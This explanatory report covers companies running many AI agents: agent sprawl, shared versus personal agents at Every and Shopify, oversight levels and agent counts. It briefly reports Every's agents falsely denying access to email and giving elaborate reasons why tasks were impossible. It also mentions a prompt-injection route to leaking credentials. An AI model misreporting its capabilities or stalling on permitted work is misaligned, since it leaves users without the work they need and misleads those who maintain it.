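# How organisations use multiple AI agents: consolidation and human accountability

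## What does it mean to run many AI agents, or one?

An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it use tools and take a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot can answer a question about an invoice, while an agent can open the invoice, compare it with the purchase order and approve it for payment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a study of 30 well-known agents, found that most appeared, or gained their agentic features, in 2024 and 2025.

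Companies rarely stop at one AI agent. The sales team gets one with its customer database, finance builds another, and the IT department buys a third from a different supplier. IBM calls this kind of uncontrolled growth "agent sprawl", and notes that even agents approved by the IT department add to it if no one coordinates them. Deloitte expected sprawl to increase during 2026. IBM sells software for managing agents and Deloitte sells advice, so both have an interest in the problem being large. Sprawl raises the questions of whether companies will reduce the number of agents and who is accountable when one gets something wrong. Both are hard to discuss without first deciding what counts as one agent.

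There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. As a working threshold, Staufer and colleagues required a product to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, and to be able to change things on a computer as well as read them. Companies often use the word more loosely. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey of 107 enterprises by the trade publication VentureBeat, in which 35% of respondents said that only 1% to 25% of their systems were true multi-step agents and that the rest were mostly basic assistants. A company that reports 40 agents may therefore have only ten, with chatbots making up the rest.

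### What an agent consists of

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists eight components of an agent. The central component is the model, which takes in and produces text. Instructions set out the agent's role and limits in ordinary language. Memory stores information from earlier work, and planning is the model's trained ability to produce a series of steps for a task. Tools let the agent carry out those steps in other systems, such as a database or a payment service, and protocols are the standard formats for communicating with those systems. Controls restrict what the agent can access and do, and logs record what it did.

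These parts work in a loop. Software sends the model its instructions and the task. The model returns text that names a tool and its inputs. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, repeating these steps until the model produces a final answer. *Scaling Managed Agents*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, names the parts of the system around the model. The harness is the program that runs the loop, the sandbox is the closed-off environment where the agent runs code and edits files, and the session is the running log of everything that has happened. Anthropic first kept all three in one container, a sealed unit of software, and lost the session whenever the container failed. It then separated them so that engineers can replace any one without disturbing the others.

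Permissions deserve more care than the rest because a company can set them in two places. It can write "never approve more than £10,000" in the instructions, which the model may fail to follow. Or it can set the limit in the payment system, which will refuse any larger payment whatever the model produces. IMDA recommends the second approach for human approvals, where possible. Anthropic took a similar approach to passwords and access tokens. Its original design kept them in the same container as the code that the model wrote, so an attacker who planted malicious text in a document might have got the model to reveal them. Anthropic moved them to places that the code cannot reach.

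The parts also become outdated at different speeds. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit of how much text it could take in, so they added resets to the harness. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, did not do this, and someone had to notice that the resets were no longer needed. People also have to correct an agent, update its instructions and repair its connections, and much of the argument about how many agents a company should have is about who will do this upkeep.

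### Three things a company can consolidate

Walmart illustrates why "one agent" is ambiguous. In *All in on Agents*, its technology chief, Suresh Kumar, wrote that a growing collection of agents could become "overwhelming and confusing", even if each one was useful. Walmart's answer was four "super agents", one each for customers, employees, business partners and software developers. *Walmart—yes, Walmart—says AI agents are its future* (Del Rey, 2025) described them as managers that route tasks to more specialised agents. A month later, Walmart had five super agents to coordinate about 200 task-specific agents, according to a company executive in SiliconANGLE's *Walmart embraces agentic AI with major machine learning platform upgrade* (2025).

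By August 2025 Walmart had five agents that people talked to, but about 205 running in total. IMDA calls this arrangement the supervisor pattern, in which one agent uses others much as it would use any other tool. Agents can also work in sequence, each passing its output to the next, or at the same time, handing work to one another as needed. A person typing into a single chat window may be unable to tell which of these arrangements is behind it. One good reason to keep the specialist agents separate is that a company can give each one only the tools and permissions its job requires.

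Consolidation, then, can mean a move to fewer of three different things.

The most visible agents are the ones employees talk to directly. The main distinction among them is between a personal agent, which one employee sets up and usually maintains, and a shared agent, which a team or a whole organisation uses and designated staff maintain.

The agent platform beneath them is the common software that handles sessions, permissions, tools and logs for several agents. Shopify, for example, runs its company-wide agent as one "profile" on an internal platform. A profile is little more than a bundle of instructions, skills and settings, so Shopify can add a second agent without building a new platform. Consolidating the platform this way makes agents easier to add, so organisations will probably run more of them.

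The survey that Plumb reported suggests that enterprises are not consolidating on a single supplier. It found that 85% used two or more platforms for coordinating agents, and the median was three. Plumb attributed this largely to distrust of relying on any single vendor. The sample is small, and the "platforms" range from complete products to toolkits for programmers, so using three is less significant than it sounds. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with a general move towards consolidation.

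Counting suppliers can also mislead, because agents from different suppliers may run on the same models. Almost all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined depend on three model families, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Nine let the customer choose between model providers, but others do not. HubSpot's agents, for example, work only with OpenAI's models. A company that buys agents from five vendors to spread its risk could therefore lose all five at once if they rely on the same model provider and it has an outage.

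### One invoice at an invented firm

Tarnbrook is an invented company, so what happens there is not evidence. It sells industrial pumps and has 500 employees and 40 AI agents, each shared by one team. The agents run on two platforms, and all use models from one supplier.

If Tarnbrook adds an assistant to its chat software that passes each request to the right team's agent, employees deal with one agent while the firm runs 41. If it instead moves its 40 existing agents onto one platform, employees notice no change, but the next agent costs less to build. If it then signs up a second model supplier as insurance against outages, it has more suppliers even though it has consolidated its platforms.

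One of the 40 agents approves invoices. The table follows an invoice for a replacement compressor, priced at £8,400.

| Step | Who or what acts | Where a person could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A workshop manager asks for the compressor | The budget holder approves or refuses |
| Order | A buyer sends the supplier a purchase order | The buyer can question the price or choose another supplier |
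| Delivery | A warehouse worker records its arrival | The worker can report a missing or damaged item |
| Invoice arrives | The supplier's email triggers the agent, which extracts the amount, invoice number and order number | A clerk sees the invoice only if the agent cannot read it |
| Approval | The agent compares invoice, order and delivery record, and approves if they agree and the amount is below £10,000 | A clerk decides on mismatches and on anything of £10,000 or more |
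| Payment | The accounting system adds the invoice to Thursday's batch | The finance manager releases the batch or holds it |
| Afterwards | The log keeps a record of each step | A reviewer checks a sample every month and can ask for money back |

The compressor arrives, the three documents agree and the supplier gets its £8,400. But the supplier has just changed its billing software, which reissues corrected invoices under new numbers. A week later the supplier sends the compressor invoice again with a corrected address. The agent's instructions tell it to reject any invoice number it has seen before, which worked until the supplier changed its software. This number is new, the order and delivery record still match, and the amount is below the limit, so the agent approves the invoice. On Thursday the finance manager releases a batch of 130 payments that includes the second £8,400.

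The chance of a person catching this depended on how Tarnbrook had set up the agent. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the tightest, a person reviews every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment. Tarnbrook uses the third, where the agent needs approval only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount. At the loosest, people watch the agent and may audit its work afterwards. At either of the two tighter levels, a clerk would have seen the second invoice but might not have remembered the first. At the loosest, the check would have been left to an audit after the money had gone.

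IMDA also publishes a case from Dayos, a company that sells automation software, which shows one way to choose between such settings. Dayos graded its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. By those criteria, a payment to a supplier probably belongs in the middle group, because it is much harder to reverse than a password reset.

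People can also intervene by stopping the agent, but this is less dependable than it sounds. Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop controls for 20 of the 30 products they examined. On business platforms, the only option is sometimes to stop every agent at once or to withdraw the agent from service. If Tarnbrook's platform worked like that, a clerk who spotted the duplicate on Wednesday might have to either let one bad payment through or stop 20 agents.

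### Who does the work and who answers for it

People often confuse four relations to a piece of work, and the duplicate payment shows how they differ. The agent did the task. The clerk who handles exceptions, the finance manager who released the batch and the reviewer who samples the log each had some part in overseeing it. Human oversight here means checking, correcting or stopping an agent's work before, during or after it acts.

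Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a result, whether or not the law attaches a penalty. At Tarnbrook, the head of accounts payable is the agent's named owner, the person who must answer for it. The head of accounts payable never saw either invoice but must still explain to the finance director why the firm paid twice. IBM recommends that companies keep a registry of every agent, with its purpose, its owner and the data it can reach, and warns that companies respond to mistakes far more slowly when they cannot quickly tell which team is responsible.

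Liability, the legal responsibility to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, may fall on none of these people. Tarnbrook bears the loss until the supplier repays it, and whether the platform's vendor owes Tarnbrook anything depends on the contract and the law.

A firm can answer one of these questions well without having answered the others. For example, a clerk may oversee an agent while its owner, who does none of the overseeing, is accountable for it. Outside suppliers complicate things further. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent of this kind as a joint product in which the platform's maker cannot foresee every use, the customer cannot inspect the model, and neither fully controls what the other contributes. At Tarnbrook, the head of accounts payable is accountable for a system that no one at the firm can fully inspect.

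### Two claims

In Lenny's Newsletter's *The AI paradox* (2026), a podcast interview from May, Dan Shipper predicted that companies will move to fewer, shared agents, typically a single "super agent" for the whole firm. He also said that an agent "really needs a human who cares about it", and stops being much use once that person loses interest. Shipper had first-hand experience as chief executive of Every, a media and software company that had given each employee a personal agent. Every (2026) reported the same month that it was changing to shared ones. It also sells an agent product built on the idea.

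Shipper expects shared agents because upkeep is tedious and most employees will not do it, so a company does better to pay one engineer to look after one agent for everybody. That reason weakens if models come to need less upkeep, and Shipper therefore expects personal agents to return. Shipper predicted a single agent "for now", but Lenny's Newsletter left those words out of its published list of Shipper's predictions, where every company "will have" one.

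Shipper's prediction is also narrow, since it concerns the agents that employees talk to and has little to do with platforms or suppliers. Shipper allowed for "little team agents" as well, and said that the company-wide agent often does one particular job, such as answering requests for data. Walmart's five super agents and 200 specialists would more or less fit the prediction. The total number of agents could rise even if Shipper is right, so a fair test is whether employees deal with fewer agents than before.

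The claim about attention has to be split in two before anyone can test it, because "attending to" an agent can mean overseeing its work or maintaining the agent itself. At Tarnbrook, a clerk who checked every invoice might have caught the duplicate, but would have had to keep checking to catch the next one. An engineer would have prevented both, without checking any invoices, by changing the rule so that the agent looked for orders the firm had already paid.

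## What happened at companies that adopted shared agents?

Shipper's two claims come from about two months at Every in the spring of 2026. During that time, the company gave each of its almost 30 employees a personal agent, began selling the same arrangement to its subscribers, and then moved to agents that serve a team or the whole company. Shipper also cited Shopify, which makes software for online shops and had built one agent for everybody, though for a different reason.

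### Every's personal agents

Every's agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps a language model available around the clock and lets people message it from ordinary chat apps. Brandon Gell, Every's chief operating officer, first used one at home. The agent, Zosia, ordered groceries and paid the nanny from its own bank account. Colleagues then set up agents for work, which soon had names and duties in Slack, the company's chat software.

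In late March Every turned the idea into a product, Plus One, an OpenClaw agent that Every hosted and customers could set up with one click. Every's *Introducing Plus One* described a "parallel organizational chart of AI coworkers" inside the firm and said "we would never go back". It also warned that OpenClaw agents needed "ongoing training and maintenance", and one employee, afraid of losing an agent, had made it write a guide to reviving it. Two weeks later Every (2026) reported that each person at the company had a dedicated agent.

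In a podcast released the same day, Every's managers recalled debating at length whether to have a single agent for everyone. They settled on one per person because an agent came to reflect its owner's expertise. People took questions about growth to Montaigne, the agent of the head of growth, Austin Tedesco. They took bug reports for Proof, a document editor Shipper had built, to his agent, R2-C2. Shipper also thought ownership made people careful. He felt responsible if R2-C2 made a mistake in public, much as a parent would for a child. Each agent had a named owner from the start, unlike the shared agents at many companies.

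Some problems were already visible in April. Shipper complained that the agents forgot a conversation after a day. When several of them shared a channel, they could keep replying to one another until somebody told them to stop. Mike Taylor, who leads technical consulting, was not using Plus One because it lacked the command-line access Taylor needed. Nobody had worked out how to pass on what an owner had taught one agent to the others. Gell, thinking aloud, noticed that nobody needed to teach a second agent revenue analysis when anyone could ask Montaigne.

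Montaigne and R2-C2 were therefore personal agents in name, but much of the company used them and one interested person looked after each. Every later adopted a similar arrangement deliberately.

### Why Every changed its mind

On 15 May, seven weeks after the launch, Every called one assistant per employee "the wrong starting point". Agents had been saying they weren't connected to apps such as email when they were. Some answered requests with "Terminated" or a yawning emoji. They followed instructions unreliably, but could explain in great detail why a task was impossible. After months of silence, Zosia posted an opinion on a competitor's marketing and, when someone asked why, replied that it was "inevitable, apparently". A few agents did well. One sped up a staff writer's work, and R2-C2 managed bug reports and feature requests for Proof. But getting an agent to work as its owner wanted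 took "constant upkeep".

Every gave two causes. OpenClaw's frequent updates fixed old faults but often introduced new ones, which caused the "Terminated" messages. Owners also had to fix their own agents whenever they broke, which suited people who like tinkering but put off everyone else. Every first planned only to replace OpenClaw with something more stable, but concluded that owners would still have to fix their own agents.

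Shipper stressed the second cause. In Every's *After Automation* (2026), an essay published six days later, Shipper wrote that personal agents "quickly get stale" once the employees they work with give up on them. More generally, an agent works less well the further it gets from a person whose job is to make sure it works. Every now has a team of AI engineers for that job.

Shipper's example of upkeep is an automation that makes slide decks. It contains 24 skills, which are written instructions for particular kinds of task, and 18 scripts, which are small programs. Each deck costs $62 in tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Someone has to maintain the skills and scripts, but if everyone shares the automation, there is only one set to maintain. Sharing doesn't reduce the token cost, because each deck costs $62 whoever owns the agent.

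Agents may go stale because people abandon them, but Every's own account suggests that people also abandoned agents because they worked badly. The agents sent error messages and denied having access to email, and people understandably lost patience. Neglect and bad work probably made each other worse. Every published no record of how well any agent worked before and after its owner stopped looking after it, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much of the damage neglect caused.

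Every also changed more than who owned the agents. One of its engineers built Claudie, a shared agent for the consulting team, by connecting Slack to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If Claudie works better than the personal agents did, the reason could be that engineers maintain it, that it does not run on OpenClaw, or that it has a narrower job. Every does not report having a comparison group, such as a few employees with personal agents on the new software, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

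Even so, the reversal is credible evidence that personal agents failed at Every. The company was selling a personal-agent product with a waiting list, so it had a strong incentive to say that they were working. Its enthusiasm for shared agents deserves more caution, because it had been just as sure of personal agents less than two months before, and it announced a new version of Plus One in the same article that reported the failure.

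### What replaced them

Every did not replace 30 agents with one. The essay described four shared agents.

| Agent | Who it serves | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Claudie | The consulting team | Writes sales proposals and first drafts of training decks, and tracks the team's tasks |
| Andy | The editorial team | Collects story ideas from Slack and turns them into digests and rough drafts for the newsletter |
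| Viktor | The whole company | Gathers growth figures, analyses user surveys and writes research memos |
| Fin | Customers who need support | Answers them by chat and email |

Fin is the only agent for which figures were reported. In one week of May, it took part in 65% of 202 support conversations and closed 81 of the 202, about 40%, without a person. A closed conversation doesn't necessarily mean a satisfied customer, and Every gave no figures from before Fin arrived. The effect on the customer service manager, Waqqas Mir, is clearer. Mir spends less time on simple questions and more on difficult cases and on improving the system that answers the simple ones.

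Every has since added an agent that anyone at the company can ask for copy edits. Shipper described it later in 2026 in a Platformer interview, *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief*. Every collected 30,000 past edits by Kate Lee, its editor in chief, used them to write the agent's instructions, and improved the instructions by testing them on old documents. Staff now tag the agent in Slack and ask for "a Kate copy edit". When Lee reviews the same text afterwards and makes further changes, the agent's instructions are updated to cover what it missed. Shipper said the results were imperfect but the arrangement was much better than having Lee edit everything.

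Every's copy-editing agent is the clearest example of Shipper's claim that an agent needs a person who cares about it. Everyone uses the agent, but its standard of good copy editing comes from one expert, Lee, and it keeps improving because Lee keeps correcting it. If Lee left or stopped checking its work, Every would learn a lot about whether the claim is true.

Personal agents also remained in use at Every. Every's *What If Slack Was Your AI Command Center* (July 2026) describes Luo Ji, a coding agent that the engineer Nityesh Agarwal built and runs on a spare laptop. Agarwal keeps a Slack channel for each project and a thread for each task, and Luo Ji posts screenshots of finished work for review. Agarwal also built Claudie, a shared agent, with much the same set-up, and both agents were in use. This fits the idea that an agent needs a willing and capable maintainer. It gives no reason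 to think that the agent must also be shared, except that such maintainers are scarce and a company has to divide their time among its staff.

### Shipper's prediction

On 24 May, Shipper predicted that each company would have one agent, "for now". In its article about the failures, published nine days earlier, Every had admitted that it did not know whether companies would end up with a single company-wide agent or "a roster of AI specialists", or even whether each department should have one agent or several. The shared agents Every was running at the time looked more like the roster.

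Shipper expects companies to start with a general agent at the top, then add more specialised ones for teams. He expects personal agents to return last, as models need less upkeep. Lenny Rachitsky, who runs Lenny's Newsletter, agreed to review the prediction in May 2027. Shipper would count it as a success if by then it was "not obviously wrong" and things seemed to be moving in the right direction.

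That test is lenient, because a company with one agent in May 2027 would be at the start of the path, one with a dozen team agents would be further along, and one with an agent for each employee might have reached the end. A stricter test would be to take companies that ask employees to maintain their own agents today and count how many have moved that work to dedicated staff a year later. If most have not, and the personal agents are still in use, Shipper was wrong about the part of the prediction that matters.

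In *We Automated Everything With AI and Tripled Our Headcount*, Shipper also argues that Every's experience should generalise, calling the company "a very good bellwether" because its staff are early adopters. This is reasonable for upkeep, since if people who test AI models for a living get tired of repairing their agents, an accounts clerk will probably get tired sooner. The argument is weaker for the remedy of sharing agents. A few engineers at a company of 30 can know everyone who uses an agent and what they need from it, but a shared agent is much harder to build and maintain for 10,000 people in departments that may not be allowed to see one another's data.

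Every has a financial interest in this prediction because customers who believe it are more likely to buy what Every sells, though that doesn't make the prediction wrong. AI Engineer's *AI media, productivity software, and consulting* lists among the company's products Every Agent, which turns recurring tasks such as reports and follow-ups into Slack workflows. Every also sells consulting to companies adopting AI. Garfinkle (2026), in *Every raises $17.5 million at $110 million valuation*, reported in November that investors had put new money into the company.

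### River, Shopify's company-wide agent

Shopify was concerned mainly with lost knowledge rather than upkeep. Each engineer had an agent on their own laptop, and whatever they worked out with it, such as a clever way to investigate an unreliable test, disappeared when the session ended. Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, wrote that with private agents "the only person who learns anything is the person at the keyboard".

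Shopify's answer was River, an agent that lives in the company's Slack. A typical task goes like this:

1. An employee tags River in a public channel and asks a question or describes a task. River does not accept direct messages.
2. River reads code, runs tests, or queries the company's data, and posts partial findings in the thread as it goes.
3. A colleague who sees the thread can join in, add a constraint or point the work in another direction. River continues with the new information.
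4. If the task requires a change to the code, River opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that waits for approval before it joins the main codebase.
5. The thread stays searchable. Shopify looks for useful patterns in these transcripts and writes them into River's skills, instructions and default settings, which later sessions then load.

In the last step, River reuses past sessions. The underlying model does not change, but written guidance accumulates, and Shopify keeps much of it alongside the code, where people can read it too. An engineer's fix on Monday can therefore inform River's work on Tuesday, even for someone in another department who never saw the original thread.

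The public channels also make human review easier, since any colleague can notice a mistake while the work is under way. However, in a busy channel each person may assume that somebody else is reading. The pull request offers a second chance to catch errors, but Shopify also has an agent that reviews pull requests, and the company describes that kind of automated work as "often no human in the loop". A merged change may therefore have been approved without a person reading it carefully.

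Shopify published its figures some time after early May 2026, about two months after River's launch. Over a recent 30-day period, River ran 59,918 sessions in 5,170 Slack channels. The sessions affected the work of more than 7,000 people, about 1,200 more than Lütke had reported in early May. The median session lasted 19 minutes and involved 50 tool calls. Shopify merged 3,536 pull requests that River had co-written, and puts River's share at one in eight of all merged pull requests.

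These are large numbers for a tool that was two months old, and River's software recorded them automatically, so they do not depend on anyone's memory. However, they measure only use. Shopify does not break the sessions down, but there was roughly one merged pull request for every 17 sessions, which suggests that people mostly used River for questions and investigations, or for changes that nobody merged.

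Shopify's post doesn't give River's merge rate, the share of its proposed changes that Shopify accepted. This is the most useful missing figure, because it should rise over time if reusing past sessions makes River better, as Shopify believes. The post gives the number of merged changes but not the number rejected, and a rising count could simply mean that more people were asking River for changes. The post also doesn't compare River's users with engineers who kept to their own agents. Some of the 3,536 changes would surely have been made anyway with an agent on a laptop, so the one-in-eight figure measures River's share of the work, not how much work it added.

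A company that copied River might also be disappointed because of how its own code is organised. In early 2024 Shopify began moving all its code into a single repository and making its development environments reproducible, so that the same code would run the same way everywhere. Shopify described this work as painful, but it meant that by the time River arrived, one agent could search the whole company's code and run almost any of it. At a company with code scattered across hundreds of repositories, a shared agent would start out able to search and run much less.

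### Aquifer, the platform under River

Other teams at Shopify saw River working and wanted their own agents for reviewing pull requests, doing research, scanning for compliance problems and many other tasks. Shopify had built one agent but had no good way to build "a hundred Rivers", so it made an agent platform called Aquifer and began moving its agents onto the platform.

Aquifer separates the session, the harness and the sandbox much as Anthropic's system does. The session is a database log that the software only adds to, and everything else is disposable. When someone replies to River in a Slack thread, Aquifer starts a fresh process, loads the log and continues the conversation. If nobody replies for a while, the process shuts down. The next reply may start a new process on a different machine, but the user still sees one continuous conversation.

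River is one profile on this platform. Others include the agent that reviews pull requests and Vanilla, which runs without a chat interface. Each profile sets its own default model and sandbox rules. The platform supports three ways of working. An agent can talk with people, as River does. Another system can trigger it when something happens, such as a pull request arriving. An agent can also run a single job and then disappear.

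Shopify is preparing to run many more agents, even though Shipper holds it up as the model of a company with a single agent. River may well remain the main one that employees talk to. Engineers may also still use the agents on their laptops, since nothing in Shopify's account suggests that River replaced them.

Unlike Every's first agents, Aquifer also divides the upkeep. One team can maintain the common software for all profiles, which deals with the kind of breakage that plagued OpenClaw. Somebody still has to keep each profile's instructions and skills up to date, and that work grows with the number of profiles. If Every's employees gave up their agents because of the breakage, a good platform could make personal agents practical again before the models improve much. Each employee would get a profile, and engineers would maintain the software beneath it. In May, Every was considering a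 similar foundation, using Anthropic's hosted service for running agents.

### Ramp and Walmart

There is much less evidence about Ramp, a financial software company. Shipper said in the interview with Lenny's Newsletter that Ramp "has one now", meaning a company-wide agent, but could not remember its name when Rachitsky asked. The remark suggests that Shopify is not alone, but it doesn't show how many people use Ramp's agent, what it replaced or whether it works.

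Walmart's case is better documented, and its design is different. Its "super agents" pass work down to specialists, whereas Shopify describes its agents as "peers, not children". If one of Walmart's super agents misroutes requests, every specialist behind it becomes harder to reach. At Shopify, a fault in River would leave the agent that reviews pull requests running, although a fault in Aquifer could stop both.

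Walmart can avoid confusing users by changing what they see, but the specialist agents remain, and each still needs an owner and someone to maintain it. The published counts date from the summer of 2025, when Walmart was introducing the arrangement, so they describe only its design. They do not show whether staff and customers found a few agents easier to use than many, or whether the number of user-facing agents stayed small.

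### Personal agents that someone else maintains

Among large companies, Salesforce, which owns Slack, comes closest to having kept personal agents. Reynar (2026) notes in *Agents everywhere, memory nowhere* that Salesforce markets its Slackbot assistant as "your personal agent for work" and sells it alongside seven other agents, one for each business function. Salesforce evidently expects customers to want both kinds.

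Salesforce tried Slackbot on its own employees first. According to the company, two-thirds of them had tried it and 80% of those kept using it, or just over half of the workforce. Users saved between two and 20 hours a week, and 96% were satisfied. These are a vendor's figures for its own product. They don't show how long someone had to keep using Slackbot to be counted as having kept it, and the people who chose to try it were probably keener than the rest. The reported savings also range from a minor convenience to half a working week, which is too wide to show how much a typical user gained.

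Still, the result is very different from Every's, and the obvious difference between the two cases is who maintains the agents. Slackbot is personal in that it draws on an employee's own conversations and records, but it is not a personal agent in the stricter sense, because Slack's engineers maintain it rather than the employee. Every hosted its Plus One agents but expected individuals to look after their own. An outside tester quoted at the launch said the hosting had reduced maintenance, but owners inside the company still had to repair their agents.

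Another possible explanation is that Slackbot, which Salesforce describes mainly as a way to find and summarise information, has fewer things that can break than an agent that wrote code, sent email and joined conversations with other agents. Every could have tested how much upkeep mattered fairly easily by having its engineers maintain half of the personal agents and leaving the other half to their owners, but it changed the arrangement for the whole company.

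## How many agents do organisations run, and is the number falling?

Shipper's prediction is about companies in general, and a few well-documented cases can't show what most companies are doing. Vendors' surveys report averages of 12 and 28 agents, and respondents expect to have more. The best usage data also show growth. Salesforce told Fortune in September 2026 that it had gone from hundreds of agents to a few, but there seems to be no repeated survey or usage record in which the average falls.

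### The main counts

The average of 12 comes from Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026), which reports a survey of 1,050 IT managers in nine countries in October and November 2025. All worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees. They expected the number of agents to grow by 67% within two years, which would bring the average to about 20. Half of the agents worked in isolation rather than as part of a larger system.

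Salesforce sells software for connecting agents, so it benefits if isolated agents sound like a problem. Isolation is often harmless. At Tarnbrook, connecting the agent that approves invoices to one that drafts job adverts would bring no benefit. Isolation matters more when two teams have unknowingly built the same agent, but Salesforce gives no figure for how often that happens.

About 70% of the agents in the survey came from suppliers, either ready-made or as part of larger software products, and organisations had built the other 30% themselves. A company's count can therefore rise when a supplier adds an agent to software the company already uses, even if nobody there chose to add one.

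Jitterbit's *The State of Agentic AI & Automation* (2026) reports a much higher average of 28 agents, which respondents expected to rise to 40 within a year. Jitterbit, which also sells software for connecting business systems, surveyed more than 1,500 businesses. The two surveys covered different companies, and a few companies with very many agents can raise an average sharply.

Alcon, which makes eye-care products, is one of those companies. An article by Salesforce quotes Sreenivasa Patibandla, who runs Alcon's system integrations, as saying that "everyone went and built their own agents" and that the company ended up with more than 900. If Salesforce's average covers all 1,050 respondents, they reported about 12,600 agents in total, the same number as 14 companies with 900 each. Companies like Alcon may be rare, but the survey may have missed some agents because it asked IT managers,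 who may not know about every agent that other employees have built. At Alcon, those other employees built many of the agents.

Salesforce also has usage records, which don't depend on what managers know. Salesforce (2026) analysed businesses on Agentforce, its agent platform. The average business had five agents in February 2025 and 13 in April 2026, according to OODAloop's *Agentic AI workforce is more than doubling year on year, says Salesforce* (2026).

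The largest number is a forecast from Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice to IT departments. In April it predicted that the average "global Fortune 500 enterprise" would have over 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025.

| Number of agents | Source | Sample and date | What counted as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 on average, about 20 expected | Salesforce survey | 1,050 IT managers, October to November 2025 | AI that reasons about goals and carries out tasks on its own, including tools that schedule meetings |
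| 5 on average, rising to 13 | Salesforce usage records | Businesses with active agents every month, February 2025 to April 2026 | An agent that a business had activated on Agentforce |
| More than 900 | Alcon, quoted by Salesforce | One company, over about a year | No definition given |
| Fewer than 15, rising to over 150,000 | Gartner forecast | The average very large company, 2025 to 2028 | No definition given |

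These figures measure different things, so they don't show a rise from 12 to 900 to 150,000. The two Salesforce averages are similar, but the survey asked about agents from every supplier, while the usage records cover only Agentforce. A business with 13 agents on Agentforce may well have others elsewhere. Alcon is a single company that Salesforce chose because its number was striking. Gartner did not explain how it reached its forecast.

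### What Gartner's forecast implies

Gartner forecasts a 10,000-fold increase in the number of agents in three years, or more than 20-fold a year. The average number of agents on Agentforce grew by about 7% a month. At that rate, 13 agents in April 2026 would become roughly 110 by the end of 2028.

The companies in Fortune's Global 500 employ roughly 70 million people, or about 140,000 each, so Gartner's forecast of 150,000 agents per company would mean slightly more than one agent per employee. If Gartner meant Fortune's list of American companies, which are less than half that size on average, it would mean more than two. In 2025, by Gartner's figure, a Global 500 company had fewer than one agent for every 9,000 employees.

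So the forecast makes more sense if Gartner expects nearly every employee to have or build an agent. It makes little sense as a prediction about departmental agents like Tarnbrook's. Gartner also advises companies to set rules for who can create and share agents, which suggests that it expects many employees to do so.

Much of the growth could also come from a change in how people count. Salesforce reports that 83% of its employees regularly use Slackbot. That is one agent if you count products, but tens of thousands if you count each employee's Slackbot separately. Buying one product and changing the counting rule could give a company most of the increase between Gartner's 2025 and 2028 figures.

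Gartner's forecast and Shipper's prediction therefore conflict less than they seem to. Shipper thinks personal agents will eventually return. If they returned in 2028, a company could have one agent in 2027 and 150,000 a year later.

### How many of them are really agents?

Many of the systems in these counts would probably not meet any strict definition of an agent. Sinequa's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 740 senior leaders at companies with at least 5,000 employees. Of these, 51% said their company had agents in live production. Respondents also classified their most advanced system as one of six types, ranging from a simple chatbot to several agents working together. Only 24% had deployed a system that could carry out tasks on its own. Most of the others had assistants that look up information, or software that follows a fixed series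 of steps.

The gap may be even wider. Elsewhere Sinequa puts the share with live agents at 76%, apparently because that figure includes companies that had only just started using them.

Sinequa belongs to ChapsVision, which sells agent software and gains if buyers doubt its rivals' agents. The 24% figure also depends on respondents having classified their own systems correctly, yet only 13% said they could easily tell an agent from an assistant or a chatbot. The broad finding is still believable, because executives have good reasons to describe a chatbot as an agent and few to do the opposite. It would also help explain why OutSystems' *Agentic AI Goes Mainstream in the Enterprise* (2026) reported that 96% of organisations were already using agents "in some capacity".

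The number of agents an organisation runs depends heavily on what counts as an agent. In the VentureBeat survey that Plumb reported, respondents were asked what share of their company's systems were true multi-step agents, and only 16% put it above half. Taking the midpoint of each range they could choose gives an average of about a third, which would reduce Salesforce's average of 12 agents to four. This is a rough estimate that combines two different samples. Sinequa's ratio can't be applied to Salesforce's average in the same way, because Sinequa counted companies and not agents.

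Counting chatbots as agents also affects what a falling count would mean. A company with four agents and eight chatbots could switch off the chatbots and report a fall from 12 agents to four without having consolidated any agents.

### Are companies moving to fewer agents?

Salesforce's usage records are the best place to look for a decline because they track the same businesses on the same platform. They exclude any business that stopped using its agents, even for a month, or moved to a different supplier. But they would still include a business that went from 13 agents to one, as long as it kept using that one. If many of Salesforce's regular customers had consolidated in this way, the average number of agents should have fallen, or at least stopped rising, but it more than doubled.

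The average agent could use two skills at the beginning of 2025 and six by the end of the year, according to Salesforce. The number of agents also rose, whereas merging narrow agents into general ones would be expected to reduce it. One reason for the rise may be that businesses now take about two days to create an agent, less than half as long as in February 2025. A team that wants an agent may find it easier to make another than to ask whether a colleague's would do.

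Salesforce says that healthcare and manufacturing companies use "fewer, but more sophisticated agents" than retailers and travel companies. This is a difference between industries, but it doesn't show that any company has cut the number of agents it runs.

Other repeated measurements are less helpful. Salesforce surveys IT managers every year, but the headline finding of the previous edition, *Integration Key as 93% of IT Leaders Turn to AI Agents* (2025), was the share of managers who had agents or planned to, not the number of agents they had. The next edition could allow a proper comparison if Salesforce asks for the number again.

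Databricks, which sells data and AI software, has usage records from more than 20,000 organisations. Milburn (2026), in *Enterprise AI*, reported that their use of multi-agent systems grew by 327% over four months of 2025. This gives no sign that the number of agents is falling, but the growth may be from a very small base, and use can grow without the number of agents growing.

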